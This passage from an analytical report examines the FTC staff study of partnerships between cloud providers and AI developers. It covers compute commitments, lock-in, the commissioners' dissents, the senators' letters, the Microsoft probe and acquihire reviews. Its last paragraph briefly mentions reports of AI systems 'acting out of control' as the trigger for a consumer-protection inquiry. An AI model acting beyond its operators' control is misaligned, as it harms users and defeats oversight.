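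The term "circular spending" also fits these contracts less well than it did the earlier ones. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by October 2026, according to EconoTimes. That is about a sixth of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon, so most of the money will have to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors. At the assumed serving cost of 60 cents per dollar of revenue, Amazon would make $44 billion on the contract, more than twice its investment. The arrangement once made a risky investment cheaper for Amazon, but it could now be worth more as a sales contract if Anthropic can pay.

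About $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the year from October 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. Anthropic also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its customers, however, can leave whenever they like, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes this mismatch as a threat to its margins if growth slows.

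### Adding a cloud and leaving one

The partnerships covered by the FTC staff report did not permanently tie either developer to a single cloud provider. Exclusivity ended, and OpenAI and Anthropic now both work with several providers. For Anthropic, the benefits of building on several kinds of chip were also great enough to justify the technical work.

But neither company has had to leave its original partner. Demand has grown so fast that both could add new suppliers while buying more from the old ones. Anthropic signed many of its deals in a rush to serve more customers than it had expected, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. A developer short of computing will add a second cloud even if leaving the first would be ruinously expensive. Lock-in would face a better test if demand fell, or if a developer wanted to move much of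 its existing work to a cheaper provider. Anthropic could then cancel the SpaceX agreements, but would still owe Amazon and Google their minimum payments.

The evidence against foreclosure is stronger, at least for the largest companies. Microsoft sells computing to Anthropic, the closest rival of its partner OpenAI, and Amazon sells it to OpenAI. Nscale and Lambda, which are far smaller than the three big clouds, have each won contracts worth more than $40 billion. These deals are weaker evidence about start-ups like those that one provider turned away in 2023, which needed chips for short periods and could not commit to spending billions of dollars.

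## How commissioners, critics and enforcers responded

FTC staff set out their concerns about foreclosure, switching costs and confidential information in the "Areas to Watch" section of their report. All five commissioners voted to release the report, but two of them thought the Commission should have left that section out.

### The vote and Khan's description

The commissioners voted 5–0 "to allow staff to issue the report", according to the FTC's press release. The vote let staff publish their views without making them the Commission's. The two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, each wrote a statement "concurring and dissenting" and joined the other's. Neither had voted to begin the study, because they joined the Commission in the spring of 2024, after it had issued the orders.

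Lina Khan, the chair, described the findings more boldly than staff did. In the press release she said the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs" and expose confidential information in ways that harm competition. The same release said staff had found that the partnerships "may impact access to certain inputs" and "may increase switching costs". "Can" and "may" are close in meaning, but Khan's other terms are stronger. "Lock-in" suggests that customers are stuck with a supplier, not just that leaving would be more expensive. "Deprive" clearly implies a loss for start-ups, while an "impact" on access could be small or even helpful.

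The evidence for Khan's three claims is uneven. Contracts and internal records showed that developers gave their partners sensitive information, and spending commitments make it costlier for developers to leave. The evidence on start-ups is weaker. Staff found that one provider was unable to serve a growing number of them, but did not find that any provider had turned one away to protect its partner. The FTC said in the release that Khan would also issue a separate statement, so the quotation may not give her full view.

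### Ferguson's objection to the predictions

*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) described two opposite dangers. The government could "charge headlong to regulate AI" and stifle the technology or drive it abroad. The big technology companies could also gain control of AI developers and blunt what might be the most serious challenge yet to their dominance. Ferguson voted to publish because Congress, state officials and the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked, and he thought the company documents added to what was already public.

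Ferguson objected that Section 5 rested on too little evidence. Staff had finished within a year and had looked at only three partnerships between five companies. He accepted that speed may have been necessary in a fast-moving industry, but argued that such a study could not support broad conclusions about the industry's future, "or even about the partnerships themselves". He pointed out that staff had conceded as much by hedging throughout the section and writing that analysing the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope. He wrote that readers should skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

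The staff's answer is in the section's title, which refers to areas to watch. Naming such an area requires less evidence than claiming to have found harm, and an agency that studies an industry to guide its later work has good reason to record what it would check next. In a blog post the same day, FTC technology staff listed some of those checks, such as how cloud providers share information among their AI, investment and cloud teams, and whether they steer customers towards their own models.

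Ferguson was right that the study could not support forecasts about the market, but his advice to skip Section 5 goes too far. The section also contains evidence from documents the FTC compelled the companies to produce, including the complaint that a few large customers were hoarding scarce chips and the provider's remark about learning the "art" of refining models from its partner. Staff could have addressed much of his objection by moving that evidence into the descriptive part of the report and cutting the predictions.

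### Holyoak and contract terms about speech

Holyoak had dissented in July 2024 when the FTC published an earlier 6(b) report, on the companies that manage prescription drug benefits. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) agreed with Ferguson about Section 5 but wrote that the rest of the report described the partnerships in more detail than anyone had published before. She thought it left "no doubt" about the significant roles that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play in shaping AI products and markets.

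She also suggested that the FTC might examine a subject staff had not pursued, whether contracts between these companies contain terms or design requirements meant to reshape consumer products in ways that restrict free speech. Some cloud providers, she said, had shown a willingness to censor certain viewpoints, and some of the companies had made commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop AI. Generative AI can also work out of users' sight, for example in platforms' content moderation systems.

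A cloud provider could in principle do this, for instance by making a developer's access to its marketplace depend on a content policy. Holyoak cited no contract that did so. Like the staff, she suggested an area to watch, but the staff had contracts and internal documents to support several of theirs.

### Outside readings

The most dismissive reading came from the Lexington Institute, a Virginia think tank. In *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, Steidler wrote that the FTC had investigated how large technology companies might be harming AI competition "and found nothing". He compared Khan to a reckless prosecutor who gets an indictment on the front page while the later acquittal is buried.

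Staff reported no violation, but that does not clear the companies, because a 6(b) study is not meant to decide whether anyone broke the law. Staff also found exclusivity terms, parity clauses and flows of confidential information that had not been public in such detail. Steidler's evidence of healthy competition is thin. He cited Google's aim of having 500 million people use Gemini by the end of 2025, which shows that Google was competing with OpenAI but not that a start-up without a cloud partner could. He also cited $178 billion of venture funding for American companies in 2024, but that figure includes companies outside AI.

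Lawyers who advise companies tried to predict what the FTC would do, and their forecasts changed within months. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025), first published a week after the FTC's report, predicted closer scrutiny of AI. The firm relied on the two Republicans' statements, which criticised Section 5 but expressed distrust of large technology companies. The firm acknowledged that the report's limits made it a weak basis for an enforcement case.

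By August 2025 the FTC's leadership and the White House's AI policy had changed. Ferguson had replaced Khan as chair two days after Donald Trump's inauguration. In March Trump dismissed the two remaining Democratic commissioners, Alvaro Bedoya and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, and in April a third Republican, Mark Meador, joined. Trump had also repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had encouraged the FTC to use its powers to keep AI markets competitive. Weber and Levesque, in *Cloud service-AI partnerships*, concluded that the FTC was unlikely to act against the partnerships if doing so could impede AI development. They thought it more likely to act if a large cloud provider used its dominance to stifle innovation or keep developers from the inputs they needed.

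They based this partly on what the commissioners had said since. Ten days after the inauguration, Holyoak urged restraint towards AI and said the FTC should concentrate on fraud and on understanding the industry. In June she described competition among large language models as strong, but warned that high fixed costs and economies of scale could eventually leave fewer companies. In a May statement on a merger between two software companies, Ferguson wrote that "upstarts cannot take on dominant incumbents without tremendous resources", and that investors will not provide those resources unless they can earn a return.

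That reasoning supports the defence of the partnerships, since OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have trained their models without billions of dollars in outside funding. But it does not resolve Ferguson's own worry, because much of that money came from the incumbents.

Weber and Levesque also noted that pressure could come from a party to one of the deals. The Wall Street Journal had reported in June 2025 that OpenAI executives were discussing whether to publicly accuse Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour as a tactic in their negotiations over OpenAI's restructuring. The two companies agreed on the restructuring that October.

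### The senators' letters

In April 2025 two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden, wrote to Google and Anthropic, and to Microsoft and OpenAI, asking for information about their partnerships by 21 April. They did not write to Amazon about its partnership with Anthropic, although its reported investment was then larger than Google's. The companies could decline the senators' requests, unlike the FTC's orders.

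*Warren, Wyden Launch Investigation into Google, Microsoft Partnerships with AI Developers* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) sets out the senators' concern that the deals might violate antitrust law, raise prices and reduce choice. The senators also feared that such deals could be mergers in practice but avoid the usual review. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department of many large acquisitions before completing them, and none of the three partnerships had gone through that process.

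Weber and Levesque explain why, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting. Microsoft's investment did not give it control of OpenAI as the Act defines it, and OpenAI was a nonprofit, which the Act exempts whatever the size of the deal. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic through convertible notes, a form of debt that turns into shares at a later funding round, and investors do not have to report such notes until they convert. Slaughter had accused the cloud providers in January 2024 of designing the deals to avoid notification. But convertible notes are also common in start-up finance because they let investors put off agreeing on a company's value, so their use alone does not show that the cloud providers meant to avoid notification.

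The senators went further than FTC staff on one point. They said individuals had sat on the boards of both a cloud provider and a developer, and called this a "blatant violation of U.S. antitrust law". The description fits Reid Hoffman, who spent years on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI. US law generally forbids one person from being a director of two competing companies, subject to thresholds and exceptions. Whether Hoffman's seats broke that rule would depend on how far the companies competed at the time.

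The senators also wrote that the FTC had warned of risks such as "locking in the market dominance of large incumbent technology firms". Staff quoted that phrase from an article Khan published in The New York Times in May 2023. The article was about the spread of AI in general, and it appeared more than four months before Amazon and Anthropic announced their partnership and before the FTC had ordered any of the companies to produce documents. The senators had a basis for linking the phrase to the study because staff quoted it, but it is not one of the study's findings.

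Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) repeated the quotation in a letter to the FTC and the Justice Department, still without naming Khan. This supports part of Ferguson's case against publishing Section 5, because even careful hedges offer little protection once others quote the report without them.

### The Microsoft investigation

The FTC was already investigating Microsoft when staff published their report, and unlike the 6(b) study, that investigation could lead directly to a case. Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (November 2024), a Bloomberg story, described a demand for information about cloud computing, software licensing, cybersecurity and AI. The demand ran to hundreds of pages, and Khan had personally approved it. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had received the document, a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena.

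Most of the questions concerned Microsoft's software licences. Competitors complained that the terms made Windows and Office harder or more expensive to use on other companies' clouds. About a third concerned AI, according to *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025). The FTC wanted to know what Microsoft had spent on training models and obtaining data since 2016, and whether profits from its other businesses gave it an edge over other AI companies. The agency had also been examining whether Microsoft structured the OpenAI deal as a partnership to avoid a merger investigation.

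One theory in the investigation applies directly to that partnership. Microsoft cut back its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI. If it would otherwise have built a strong competing model, the investment removed a potential rival. But Nylen and colleagues report that Microsoft's projects were scattered across several divisions and were not producing the results Satya Nadella wanted, which suggests that customers may have lost little. Microsoft has also since gone back to developing its own models.

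Executives at the provider in the 6(b) study who saw no sense in paying for generative AI twice had reasoned similarly. Staff did not name the provider, so its document cannot be counted as evidence against Microsoft.

The accounts by Fortune, Nylen and colleagues, and Bloomberg do not mention the 6(b) study. The investigation can't have grown out of the published report, because the FTC sent its demand about two months before the report came out. The demand followed more than a year of informal interviews with Microsoft's competitors and business partners, so the interviews began before the 6(b) orders of January 2024. FTC lawyers may have drawn on the study's documents later, but no public evidence shows that they did.

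Ferguson continued the investigation when he became chair. In early 2026 the FTC sent demands to at least half a dozen Microsoft competitors, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). It asked them about licensing on rival clouds and about Microsoft's bundling of AI, security and identity software into products such as Windows and Office. The answers could supply some of the evidence from competitors that the 6(b) study lacked, although the reported questions are mainly about software rather than the OpenAI contract.

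In June, The Verge's *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* (2026) reported that the agency seemed particularly concerned that Microsoft might be excluding competitors through its Azure business. It described a continuing investigation, not a lawsuit. Both groups of lawyers have been partly right so far, since the FTC has kept scrutinizing a large cloud provider but has brought no known case over the partnerships themselves.

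### Hiring deals, British reviews and consumer risks

On 16 January 2026 Ferguson announced that the FTC would look into "acquihires", deals in which a large company hires a start-up's leaders or staff, often with a licence to its technology, instead of buying the start-up. Warren's February letter says the FTC will "investigate" these deals, while the Bloomberg headline it cites has the milder "review". The letter lists three recent examples:

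| Large company | Start-up | Reported value | What the large company got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Scale AI | More than $14 billion | A 49 percent stake and the chief executive |
| Google | Windsurf | $2.4 billion | A licence, two co-founders and research staff |
| Nvidia | Groq | $20 billion | A licence, the founder and other staff |

The FTC had already opened an investigation into Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection and an informal inquiry into Amazon's with Adept. Under a federal rule, the agencies must disregard any arrangement that companies use to avoid notifying a merger, and judge the deal by its substance. That rule could matter a lot for a start-up that has lost its founders and most of its engineers. It fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well, because both kept their leaders and staff and continued to compete with their investors.

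Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed all three partnerships in the FTC study but decided it had no power to examine them as mergers, so it did not rule on whether they harmed competition. In September 2024 it found that Amazon's deal with Anthropic fell below the size thresholds in UK law. In November it found that Google's partnership with Anthropic had not given Google material influence, the lowest level of control that counts under UK merger rules. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gone on to acquire control of it.

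The FTC's most recent inquiry into AI developers falls under its consumer protection work rather than antitrust. In September 2026 the agency announced that it would examine companies including OpenAI and Anthropic to gauge the risks their products pose to consumers, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms*. The announcement followed reports of AI systems acting out of control and came a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary accord on AI at the White House. The 6(b) study also covered OpenAI and Anthropic, but it examined their contracts with cloud providers rather than the safety of their products.
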